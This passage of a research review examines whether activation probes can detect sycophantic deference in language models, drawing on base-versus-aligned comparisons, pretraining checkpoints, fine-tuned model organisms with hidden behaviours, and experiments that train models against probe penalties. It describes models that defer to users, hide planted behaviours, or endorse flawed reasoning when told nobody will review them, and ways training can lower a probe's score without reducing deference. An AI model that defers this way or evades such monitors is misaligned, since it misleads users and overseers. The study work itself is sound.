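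The base and aligned directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.04 to 0.10 in the four families, and 0.19 in Qwen. The same problem affects these averages, which include cues for which the base models had almost no signal, so many of the base directions were probably mostly noise. Gupta and colleagues also fitted new directions to the base models instead of transferring a frozen probe, so their results don't show how often the aligned model's probe would raise false alarms on a base model.

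### Base models that can't read the prompt

Perhaps the base models rarely flipped because they could barely do the task. Aligned models normally receive prompts in a *chat template*, which marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Base models have had little or no training on these markers. Gupta and colleagues probably used the chat format for both versions, since they gave both identical prompts prepared with the aligned model's tokenizer.

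*Many Biases, One Circuit* compares the two formats directly. The table shows how often each model switched to the cued answer, using only questions that both versions answered correctly without a cue:

| Model | Plain text: base | Plain text: aligned | Chat format: base | Chat format: aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 70% | 62% | 0% | 62% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 71% | 25% | 2% | 37% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 58% | 0% | 48% |
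| Qwen2.5-7B | 51% | 19% | 46% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25% | 8% | 20% | 15% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33% | 43% | 19% | 77% |

Switching the prompt from the chat format to plain text takes the Llama base model from never flipping to flipping on three quarters of the questions. Qwen also looks less exceptional in plain text, because its base models are the ones that can use the chat format.

Four of the six base models answered only 11% to 16% of the questions correctly in chat format, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. At that accuracy, the knowledge filter distorts the results more than it improves them. A model that always answers A, whatever the prompt, is right whenever the correct answer is A, and on those questions no user suggestion changes its answer. The filter keeps only those questions, so the model appears never to defer to the user.

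The chat template may not be the only obstacle. Base models may mainly need a cue to write an answer letter. The plain-text prompts ended with a marker for the answer, but the chat prompts apparently didn't. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* ended both formats with "Answer:" and found that the template neither created nor removed deference.

After assistant training, models favored their own answers by a margin about two to twenty times as large, so the same pressure from a user changes fewer answers. The plain-text results therefore also don't show that alignment reduces the weight models give to what users say.

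A base model needs very little training to defer in chat format. *Many Biases, One Circuit* fine-tuned the Llama base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none with a misleading cue, and tested it on 400 cued prompts that had made Meta's aligned Llama flip. The share of prompts on which the model chose the cued letter rose from about 22% to between 86% and 94%. For a version fine-tuned on 939,000 examples, the share was 80%. Even 200 examples of coding help raised it to at least 81%.

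Adding a vector to the base model's activations at one layer also raised its share of cued answers from 18% to 87%, without training it. The vector was the fine-tuned model's average activation minus the base model's, computed only on prompts without cues. Adding a random direction had no effect.

Contrasting a base model with its aligned version may be a poor way to build a deference probe. The direction came from prompts that contained no user opinion, so it can't encode what a user believes. It probably makes the model act more like an assistant answering a question, which in these models includes following suggestions. A probe along this direction would separate deferential models from base models very well, but it might score an aligned model that resists a suggestion just as highly as one that follows it.

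### Planting the first answer

Another way to avoid the knowledge filter is to write the model's first answer for it. Huang and Cai (2026) did this in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* at 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages, including 504 checkpoints saved during pretraining. A lineage is the sequence of versions from early pretraining to one released model.

Huang and Cai's main test uses 240 short moral accounts. In one, the narrator bakes cookies with peanuts for a friend who has a deadly nut allergy. The user asks whether what the narrator did was wrong or acceptable, and the researchers insert the assistant's first verdict. The user then states an opinion, challenges the verdict or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict. The researchers run every account with both possible first verdicts, so that a model's preference for the word "wrong" isn't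 mistaken for deference. They mark the speakers with plain labels that base models can read.

Let P(r, u) be the probability that the second verdict is "wrong" when the planted verdict is r and the user supports u, with W for wrong and A for acceptable. Their measure of deference is

$$\delta = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[P(W,W) + P(A,W) - P(W,A) - P(A,A)\right]$$

This is half the average change in the verdict when the user switches sides, so its maximum is 0.5. For capitulation to a stated opinion, they take how often the model abandons the planted verdict when the user opposes it, and subtract how often it does so after the neutral remark:

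$$S_{\text{op}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\left(1 - P(W,A)\right) + P(A,W)\right] - F_{\text{neutral}}$$

Suppose the model answers "wrong" 90% of the time when the planted verdict and the user's verdict are both "wrong", and 10% of the time when both are "acceptable". It answers "wrong" 30% of the time when the planted verdict is "wrong" and the user's is "acceptable", and 70% of the time when the two are reversed. Deference is then (0.9 + 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.1)/4 = 0.30. The model abandons the planted verdict 70% of the time when the user disagrees with it. If it also does so 20% of the time after a neutral remark, capitulation is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50.

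At the end of the first stage of pretraining, OLMo-3 7B abandoned 46% of planted verdicts after the neutral remark, which applied no pressure.

In most lineages, the base model already yielded to users before post-training, the assistant training that follows. The OLMo-3 7B base model had a deference score of 0.42 and a capitulation score of 0.54. Late in its pretraining, capitulation had risen from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps when the developers added data containing instructions. Apertus v1 8B yielded little until supervised fine-tuning, when its capitulation score rose from 0.10 to 0.27. Across 29 lineages, post-training changed capitulation scores by a median of 0.11, with increases in some and decreases in others.

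These results seem to conflict with *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, in which base models mostly kept their answers when the user asked "Are you sure?" That study challenged correct answers that the models had chosen themselves. The model might have rejected half of Huang and Cai's planted verdicts anyway, so abandoning them is easier and sometimes right. Their main capitulation score also uses an opposing opinion, which gives the model an alternative. With challenges that offered no opposing opinion, even OLMo-3 7B's score rose only from −0.03 to 0.17 when instruction data was added to training.

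### Which questions a model yields on

Two models can yield equally often but on different questions. Huang and Cai therefore made an *item map* for each checkpoint, recording how strongly pressure affects its verdict on each account. They tested how well an earlier checkpoint's map predicts the released model's map, after accounting for how the earlier checkpoint answers without pressure:

$$I = 1 - \frac{\text{error using the unpressured answers and the map}}{\text{error using the unpressured answers alone}}$$

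An I of 0.85 means that adding the map removes 85% of the remaining squared error on accounts not used for fitting. The table gives I for stated opinions. A sibling is another released model or training route that started from the same base:

| Released model | Base | Own fine-tuned checkpoint | Own preference-trained checkpoint | Best sibling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B Instruct | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
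| OLMo-3 7B Think | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| OLMo-3 32B Instruct | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.17 |
| OLMo-3 32B Think | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.21 |
| Tülu-3 8B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.19 |
| Tülu-3 70B | −0.01 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.44 |

The low scores for base models and siblings are more informative than the high scores after preference training, which are expected because these models change relatively little afterwards. On the peanut account, an opposing opinion raised the chance that Hermes-3 abandoned its planted verdict from 12% to 94%. For Meta's assistant, built from the same Llama base, it rose only from 49% to 60%.

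The exceptions are five OLMo-3 models trained from the base with reinforcement learning alone. The base predicted between 33% and 94% of the remaining variation in their maps across all kinds of pressure. This suggests that supervised fine-tuning causes much of the rearrangement.

The item maps help explain why a base model might defer often but still do badly in the base-probe protocol. Gupta and colleagues used base activations to predict the aligned model's flips, while Huang and Cai compared where base models and their aligned versions yielded. The two groups disagree about how much base models yield, but both found that base models are poor predictors of where their aligned versions will yield.

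Huang and Cai also tested whether activations improve these predictions. They read the residual stream three quarters of the way through each model and subtracted its activations after the neutral remark from those under pressure. They then added a linear readout of the differences to the prediction. The gain below is a share of the same remaining error as I:

| Activations from | Predicting | Additional gain |
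|---|---|---|
| the base | OLMo-3 7B models | 0.07 |
| the base | OLMo-3 32B models | 0.17 to 0.18 |
| the base | Tülu-3 8B | 0.18 |
| the fine-tuned checkpoint | OLMo-3 7B Instruct | 0.22 |
| the preference-trained checkpoint | OLMo-3 Instruct models | at most 0.02 |

So a base model's activations contain some information about which questions its aligned version will give in to the user on, beyond what can be predicted from the base model's own answers. This is a better-controlled version of the weak base signal, because the subtraction removes much of each question's content and the prediction already accounts for the model's behaviour.

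But activations from eight unrelated lineages also helped, and the upper end of their typical range was between 0.03 and 0.11, depending on the target. The uncertainty intervals for the base models reached that range or ended at its edge. Much of the base signal may therefore reflect properties of the accounts that any capable model would represent, such as how debatable they are. The fine-tuned 7B checkpoint was clearly above the range, which is stronger evidence of information specific to the model's own training.

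### A sycophantic character in early pretraining

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, found that directions for several traits, including sycophancy, appeared after about 0.22% of OLMo-3 7B's pretraining and could still steer the finished assistant. The sycophancy direction represents something different from the signal that alignment was found to shape, so the two findings need not contradict each other.

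Base models don't reliably follow system prompts, so the researchers described a character and had the model continue the text. One description gave the character the trait, and another gave it the opposite trait. A language model graded the continuations, and the researchers kept those that were coherent and showed the intended trait. The direction is the difference between the model's mean activations on the two sets of continuations, averaged over all words.

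This direction may capture only the ability to write flattery, not an inclination to follow the user. Gupta and colleagues instead take their directions from the end of the prompt, before any answer, by comparing prompts where the model followed a suggestion with prompts where it didn't.

In the same OLMo-3 7B lineage, Huang and Cai found that capitulation rose sharply only after instruction data was introduced, long after the persona direction had formed. So a direction that can make a model sycophantic may exist well before the model becomes more likely to give in.

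The persona results show that a low cosine similarity can be misleading. The earliest directions had a similarity of only about 0.3 with those at the end of pretraining, but early directions could still steer later models. Gupta and colleagues found much lower similarities, so their base directions may not steer the aligned models. Trying to steer the aligned models with them would test this directly.

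### What each stage of alignment adds

Researchers also disagree about which stage of assistant training matters most. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reports that sycophancy was largely established by the end of pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and that preference training often added little on three benchmarks, even though people may reward replies that agree with them. In OLMo-2, Gupta and colleagues found that flips rose from 5.3% of questions the model knew to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning. Part of this increase may come from the model learning to answer in the chat format. The direction after supervised fine-tuning already had a cosine similarity of 0.83 with the final one.

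In 12 of 13 comparisons in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, a final stage of reinforcement learning after preference training increased how much a cue raised the probability of the cued answer. The increases were modest, at most about 12 percentage points. Susceptibility also depended on the developer's methods. Meta's assistant was about 15 points less susceptible than the final Tülu-3 8B, although both started from the same Llama base.

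To locate the change, the researchers swapped the attention patterns in layers 10 to 15 between Tülu-3 8B's checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. When prompts included a suggested answer, the swap moved each checkpoint's susceptibility about 72% of the way to the other's. Gupta and colleagues found that the flip signal in Meta's assistant was clearest at layer 17. If Tülu-3 works similarly, the change happens while the model is reading the suggestion, and a deference probe should work best just after layer 15.

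## Testing probes on models fine-tuned to be more or less sycophantic

Assistant training changes so much about a model that its base version is a poor control. Researchers can compare more closely matched models by fine-tuning copies of the same assistant to defer more or less often, although this can change more than deference.

### The ideal test

The test uses a clean model and several copies fine-tuned to defer at different, known rates. It also uses a *decoy*, a copy fine-tuned in the same way to do something unrelated, such as mentioning birds in every reply. Every model answers each question with no opinion in the prompt, with a user who gives the right answer, and with a user who gives a wrong one. Comparing the three answers shows how much the model defers on that question.

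The researchers fit a deference probe on one of the deferring copies, using separate questions, and then freeze its weights and alarm threshold. They also fit a stance probe, which only has to detect that the user is mistaken, and run both probes on every model. Suppose the clean model and the decoy defer to 5% of mistaken users, a mildly deferential copy to 30%, and a strongly deferential copy to 70%. Four idealised probes would raise alarms on these shares of the prompts with a mistaken user:

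| What the probe detects | Clean | Decoy | Mild | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mistaken user | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Any fine-tuning | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Training to defer | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Deference | 5% | 5% | 30% | 70% |

Testing on the clean model shows that one probe detects the user's stance rather than deference, and testing on the decoy shows that another detects fine-tuning. The probe that detects whether a model was trained to defer passes both tests, but it gives every prompt within a single copy of the model the same score, so its AUROC within that copy is 0.5, no better than chance.

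The clean model rarely defers, so even a low false positive rate can be a problem. Suppose 10,000 conversations involve a mistaken user and the clean model defers in 500 of them. A probe that catches all 500 but has a 5% false positive rate also flags 475 of the other 9,500, so almost half of the conversations it flags are false positives.

Three existing sources each cover part of this test. *AuditBench* includes models trained to defer and many potential decoys, but none of its tools is a sycophancy probe. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes models to several levels of sycophancy and measures them all along one fixed direction. A blog post, *My Best Alignment Fix Didn't Remove Sycophancy*, describes applying a frozen probe from a deferring copy of Qwen3-8B to other versions of the model. None of the three compares the false alarms of a stance probe and a deference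 probe on the clean model.

### AuditBench's deferring models

AuditBench contains 56 fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours. The four copies that defer to users cover each combination of two methods for instilling the behaviour and two methods for training the model not to confess it.

One way to make a model deferential is to train it on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant goes along with users' mistakes, mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations. The other is to train it on 40,000 synthetic documents about a fictional model, PRISM-4, that defers to its users. These documents describe the behaviour in reports of made-up evaluations instead of demonstrating it. If a probe fitted on a copy of the model trained on the conversations also works on a copy trained on the documents, it is less likely to be detecting phrases from the training conversations.

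To measure each behaviour, the researchers generated 50 scenarios meant to provoke it and had a language model grade the replies on a 10-point scale. They counted the behaviour as present in a scenario if the reply scored at least 5. Each of the 56 models showed its behaviour more often than the original Llama did.

This confirms that fine-tuning planted the intended behavior, but an ideal probe test would need new measurements. The scenarios have no matching version without the user's opinion, so the rate can include mistakes the model would have made anyway. Another model plays the user and responds to the tested model's replies, so two copies see different prompts after the first message. The researchers tell the fine-tuned copies that they are PRISM-4, so a probe test should give the clean model the same instruction.

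The other 13 behaviours are useful as controls because the researchers planted them with the same methods. One set of copies becomes increasingly defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects. If a deference probe fires on those copies, it is probably detecting fine-tuning rather than deference. Another set flatters users in a sensible and appropriate way, and testing the probe on it would show whether the probe confuses warmth with deference.

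AuditBench's own experiments test whether an investigator agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 can name the hidden behaviour. The agent identified deference in 17 of 64 runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 41 with summaries of conversations conducted by another auditing agent, Petri.

The closest thing to a probe result comes from a steering experiment. The researchers built a direction from the difference between honest and dishonest replies, then showed the agent the model's answers when steered along it. Seeing these answers lowered the agent's success rate across all behaviours from 35.5% to 22.3%. The steered models often reported misalignment they didn't have, which led the agent to follow false leads.

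*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports much better results with a different honesty direction and steering method. On the document-trained Llama models, agents found the hidden behaviour in about 83% to 91% of runs with steering and 42% to 44% without it. The paper gives no separate figure for deference. Naming a model's hidden behaviour is also easier than identifying the replies in which it occurs, since an agent can succeed after seeing a few clear cases.

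AuditBench also includes smaller models based on Qwen3-14B, which take less compute to probe. The deferential model is not among the seven that *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* selected for showing their behaviour clearly, so researchers should measure its deference before using it. That study used only one of the four training recipes.

For other experiments, the same study built two models that come closer to the ideal comparison. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B to endorse a user's flawed reasoning when the system prompt indicates that nobody will review the reply, and to point out the flaw otherwise. They fine-tuned a control copy to point out the flaw under either prompt. A probe that detects the flawed reasoning or the system prompt should fire on both models, while a deference probe should fire only on the first. The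 study used the pair to test whether a little further fine-tuning reveals hidden sycophancy, not to test probes.

### Organisms that are too easy to detect

Fine-tuning can shift all of a model's activations, even on prompts unrelated to the behaviour being trained. Suppose it adds the same vector u to every activation. If researchers label all activations from the model fine-tuned to defer as sycophantic and all those from the original model as honest, the difference between the two groups' means will contain u. A probe that uses this difference may then separate the two models perfectly by detecting that one has been fine-tuned.

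Fitting the probe within the deferring copy avoids this. If a is the average activation when the copy defers and b is the average when it resists, both without the added vector, then

$$(a + u) - (b + u) = a - b$$

The direction no longer contains u, but the alarm threshold still depends on u, because u shifts every score in the copy by the same amount unless it is perpendicular to the direction. A threshold set on the copy may therefore be wrong for the clean model. If u lowers the copy's scores, the frozen probe will raise too many alarms on the clean model. If u raises them, the clean model's false positive rate will be misleadingly low.

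Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, propose three criteria for a useful model organism. It should show the planted behaviour when it is supposed to, keep the original model's general abilities, and produce natural text and activations. They check the first criterion on matched prompts with and without the trigger, since a model that behaves the same way on everything hasn't learned the intended behaviour.

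To measure how natural a fine-tuned model's activations are, researchers run it and the original model on 10,000 ordinary web passages and average the difference between their activations at the first five tokens. They translate this average into words and ask a language model how many of the words relate to the planted behaviour. If ordinary web text yields words about agreeing with users, a probe's success on the fine-tuned model is weak evidence that it can detect deference in a normal assistant.

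Model organisms that show the planted behaviour equally often can differ greatly on the other criteria. One published set of Gemma-2-2B models, fine-tuned to follow hidden decision rules, scored 86% as well as the original model on general conversation. Their written reasoning scored 47% on a scale where 100% means a classifier can't distinguish it from the original's. Retraining the fine-tuned models on pairs of preferred and rejected replies largely fixed both problems.

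But an unnatural model organism can also be harder to interpret. Among 19 small OLMo-2 models with planted quirks, the logit lens revealed the quirk more readily in models that had kept more of the original model's general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. A probe that fails on a model that has lost much of this knowledge might therefore work on one that has kept more of it.

The AuditBench paper includes some checks on side effects, although Wang and colleagues list it as reporting only how often its models show their behaviours. Three of the models kept 95.4% of the original model's performance on instruction-following tests, but none of the three was trained to defer to users. An earlier check had found that some models kept writing after their reply ended, producing the user's next message, because of an error in their training data. The researchers corrected the data and retrained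 the models. A probe could easily have detected this habit instead of the planted behaviour.

Wang and colleagues also recommend moving an organism's weights part of the way back to the original's:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{organism}}$$

They use this to make organisms more natural, but it could also produce the graded copies needed for the ideal test. Setting q to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 would give four models from a single deferring organism. Deference might not rise in equal steps, so it would still have to be measured in each model. Any mark left by the fine-tuning would also grow with q, so the decoy would need copies at the same four values. Otherwise, a probe that detects the mark would appear to track deference.

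### A shift in the average

*Persona Vectors* shows that fine-tuning can move a model along a sycophancy direction in a way that predicts its behaviour. Chen and Arditi's team built the direction from system prompts that encourage or discourage sycophancy. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on datasets with different amounts of sycophancy, malice, invented facts or ordinary mistakes. For each copy, they calculated

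$$\text{shift} = \frac{(\bar{x}_{\text{after}} - \bar{x}_{\text{before}}) \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

where v is the persona vector and each x̄ is the average activation at the end of the prompt. Across the fine-tuned models, the shift along a trait's vector had a correlation of 0.76 to 0.97 with how strongly the models showed the trait. When the researchers compared the shift along one trait's vector with a different trait, the correlations were lower but still between 0.34 and 0.86. A shift along the sycophancy vector is therefore a good sign that fine-tuning has changed a model's character, but a weaker sign that sycophancy in particular has increased.

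A probe can rank models correctly by sycophancy without distinguishing which of their replies are sycophantic, and pooling replies from several models can hide this. Suppose three models defer on 10, 30 and 60 of the same 100 prompts, and their projections are 0, 1 and 2 on every prompt. The correlation between projection and deference across the three models is 0.99. Pooling all 300 replies gives an AUROC of 0.75, which looks like moderate success at detecting deferential replies. But the AUROC within each model is 0.5, because all 100 of its replies have the same score.

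A shift in the average could also come entirely from prompts on which the model doesn't defer. For example, it might reflect a warmer tone, since the system prompts used to build a sycophancy vector typically encourage praise as well as agreement. To use the vector as a deference probe, researchers would need to report its AUROC within each fine-tuned model, on prompts where the user is mistaken.

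### Carrying a probe between versions of Qwen3-8B

The blog experiments on Qwen3-8B report results within each model. *I Trained an AI to Be Sycophantic*, the first post in the series, used questions from TruthfulQA to produce 3,236 examples of replies that endorse a user's false claim. Fine-tuning on them raised the model's overall sycophancy score from 0.256 to 0.467. The share of correct answers it abandoned after a challenge rose from 26% to 60%. The model also began to praise bad arguments, although the training examples covered only factual claims.

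The later post starts from a retrained deferring copy with a sycophancy score of 0.447 and compares three ways of repairing it. One uses reinforcement learning, another imitates replies corrected by a larger model, and the third trains on pairs that contrast a corrected reply with the original sycophantic one. The author fitted probes at the last token of 500 prompts, all with a false claim from the user, to predict whether a judge would call the model's reply sycophantic. The frozen probes came from the deferring copy, and the author also fitted new probes on every version:

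| Version | Sycophancy score | Frozen probe, average over layers | Frozen probe, best layer | New probe, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.256 | 0.661 | 0.801 | 0.789 |
| Deferring copy | 0.447 | – | – | 0.853 |
| Repaired by reinforcement learning | 0.169 | 0.651 | 0.723 | 0.731 |
| Repaired by imitation | 0.348 | 0.738 | 0.788 | 0.845 |
| Repaired with contrasting pairs | 0.166 | 0.701 | 0.803 | 0.877 |

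The last three columns are AUROCs. Probes fitted to shuffled labels averaged 0.523, so the frozen probes transferred at least partly to every version. The user is mistaken in every prompt, so a probe that detected only a mistaken user couldn't have produced these scores.

A model that seldom defers can still do so on predictable prompts, so these results don't show that the repaired models are still secretly sycophantic. The frozen probe also worked on the original model, before any training to defer. The author suggests that fine-tuning strengthened a direction the original model already had, but acknowledges that the probe might be relying on features of the prompts.

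The second explanation is at least as likely. In the deferring copy, the new probe worked best at layer 3 of 36, which is very early for the model to have compared the user's claim with its own knowledge. The wording and clues to a question's subject or difficulty are already available at that layer. If every version of the model is more likely to accept some false claims than others, a probe that detects those claims will transfer. The experiment doesn't control for the question or for answers the model would have got wrong anyway.

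The most surprising result is that a new probe did better on the model repaired with contrasting pairs (AUROC 0.877) than on the deferring copy (0.853). The author concludes that the repair sharpened the model's distinction between sycophancy and honesty. But with 500 prompts, each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.02, about the size of the difference. The repair may also have left only the cases that are easiest to predict. If a model starts to defer only on questions it can't answer, a probe that detects difficult questions will score higher, regardless of how the model represents deference.

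The author also removed each model's best probe direction and fitted a new probe at the same layer. On the deferring copy, the new probe did no worse (AUROC 0.869), so the information was available in other directions too. On the model repaired with contrasting pairs, the AUROC fell from 0.877 to 0.713. The post describes this as keeping 81% of the signal, but only 56% of the original AUROC above chance (0.5) remained.

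The results also varied between rounds of probing. In the first post, probes from the deferring copy had an average AUROC of 0.677 on a version repaired with ordinary preference training and 0.611 on the original. The author took this gap of 0.066 as evidence that the repair had left the sycophantic representation partly in place. But the later post gives 0.784 for ordinary preference training, from another round with a different deferring copy, and this change of 0.107 between rounds is larger than the gap.

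A relearning test gives better evidence that the repair was incomplete. When the author fine-tuned the repaired model on sycophantic examples again, it became more sycophantic in 5 steps than the original did in 50. Something from the first round of training must have survived, though it might not be the signal the probe detected.

This is one author's study of a single 8-billion-parameter model, and neither post reports a false positive rate at a fixed threshold.

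### Training against the probe

A probe that seems to detect sycophancy can also be used as a penalty during training. The probe's scores then mean something different, because training can lower them without making the model defer less.

Papadatos and Freedman tried an early version in 2024. They subtracted a multiple of their probe's sycophancy score S from the reward model's ordinary score R:

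$$\hat{R} = R - \lambda S$$

A language model wrote up to 32 reviews of each of 300 poems, and the researchers kept the review with the highest combined score. They measured how much more often a review became more positive when users said they liked the poem than when they said they disliked it. Choosing from more reviews widened this gap when the researchers selected by the ordinary reward and narrowed it when they selected by the combined score.

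This method selected among finished replies without changing the language model's weights, so the model could not learn to evade the probe. The probe was also inside a fixed reward model, so its input could change only if the text changed.

In a small reinforcement learning experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was rewarded for correct answers and penalized both for deference, as judged by another language model, and for the projection of its activations on a sycophancy persona vector. After training, the projection fell by 1.2 standard deviations, but judged deference fell by only 1.7 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant. About 73% of the drop in the projection came from the model writing different text, and the rest from processing the same text differently.

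The two penalties had very different scales. Lowering the projection by one standard deviation increased the reward as much as lowering the judge's score from 100 to 0, so the model could gain far more reward by lowering the projection. With the judge's penalty alone, judged deference fell significantly in both runs while the projection rose slightly. The experiment covered one model on one task, with a single run of the combined penalty, and a better balance between the penalties might have lowered both the projection and judged deference. It still shows that a falling projection is poor evidence of falling deference once the projection is part of the reward.

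In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) penalize a model's reliance on a concept instead of the concept's presence. They applied this penalty to OLMo-3-7B during preference training. This training makes the model more likely to abandon answers when users object, even though a judge found fewer than 1% of the training replies sycophantic. Filtering the data did little to prevent the increase.

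Let s be how strongly the model prefers the better reply in a training pair, z an activation, and v the sycophancy direction, scaled to length 1. The penalty is the average square of

$$\nu = (\nabla s \cdot v)(z \cdot v)$$

The first factor is how much the preference changes when the activation moves along v, and the second is how far the activation already extends along v. If these are 3 and 2, then ν is 6 and the penalty is 36. Training can reduce the penalty to zero by making the preference stop depending on v, which turns the 3 into 0, or by removing the activation's component along v, which turns the 2 into 0. In the first case, the model still encodes the concept but no longer acts on it.

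With this penalty, the model kept most of the benefits of preference training but changed its answers about as often as it had before that training. The method also worked on OLMo models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. The test counts how often a model changes its answer after an objection such as "That's incorrect. Acknowledge the mistake." It doesn't measure whether the model still accepts correct objections.

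After fine-tuning, the original direction still detected sycophancy, though its AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931. A newly fitted linear probe remained perfect throughout. So a model can capitulate much less while a sycophancy probe works almost as well as before. The probes may be detecting a stance signal, but they could also be recognising sycophantic wording. The tokens in the preference data that most activated the direction were mostly formatting and sentence boundaries. In the first eight layers, the direction responded to the opening words of the replies used to build it.

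The way the penalty is applied affects how well the original probe works after training. In a separate experiment on cheating, Fel and colleagues penalised a model for opening a file it had been told not to read. When training could adjust the activations directly to lower the probe's score, the original probe's accuracy fell from 98% to 57%, although the model had stopped cheating. When the score affected only the reward, the original probe remained 87% to 90% accurate. A newly fitted probe reached 97% to 98% in both cases.

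Researchers would struggle to notice a similar failure in a sycophancy probe if they checked only its average score. The score could fall because the model defers less or because the probe no longer works. To tell which, they would need to measure deference separately after training and keep a second probe out of the penalty.
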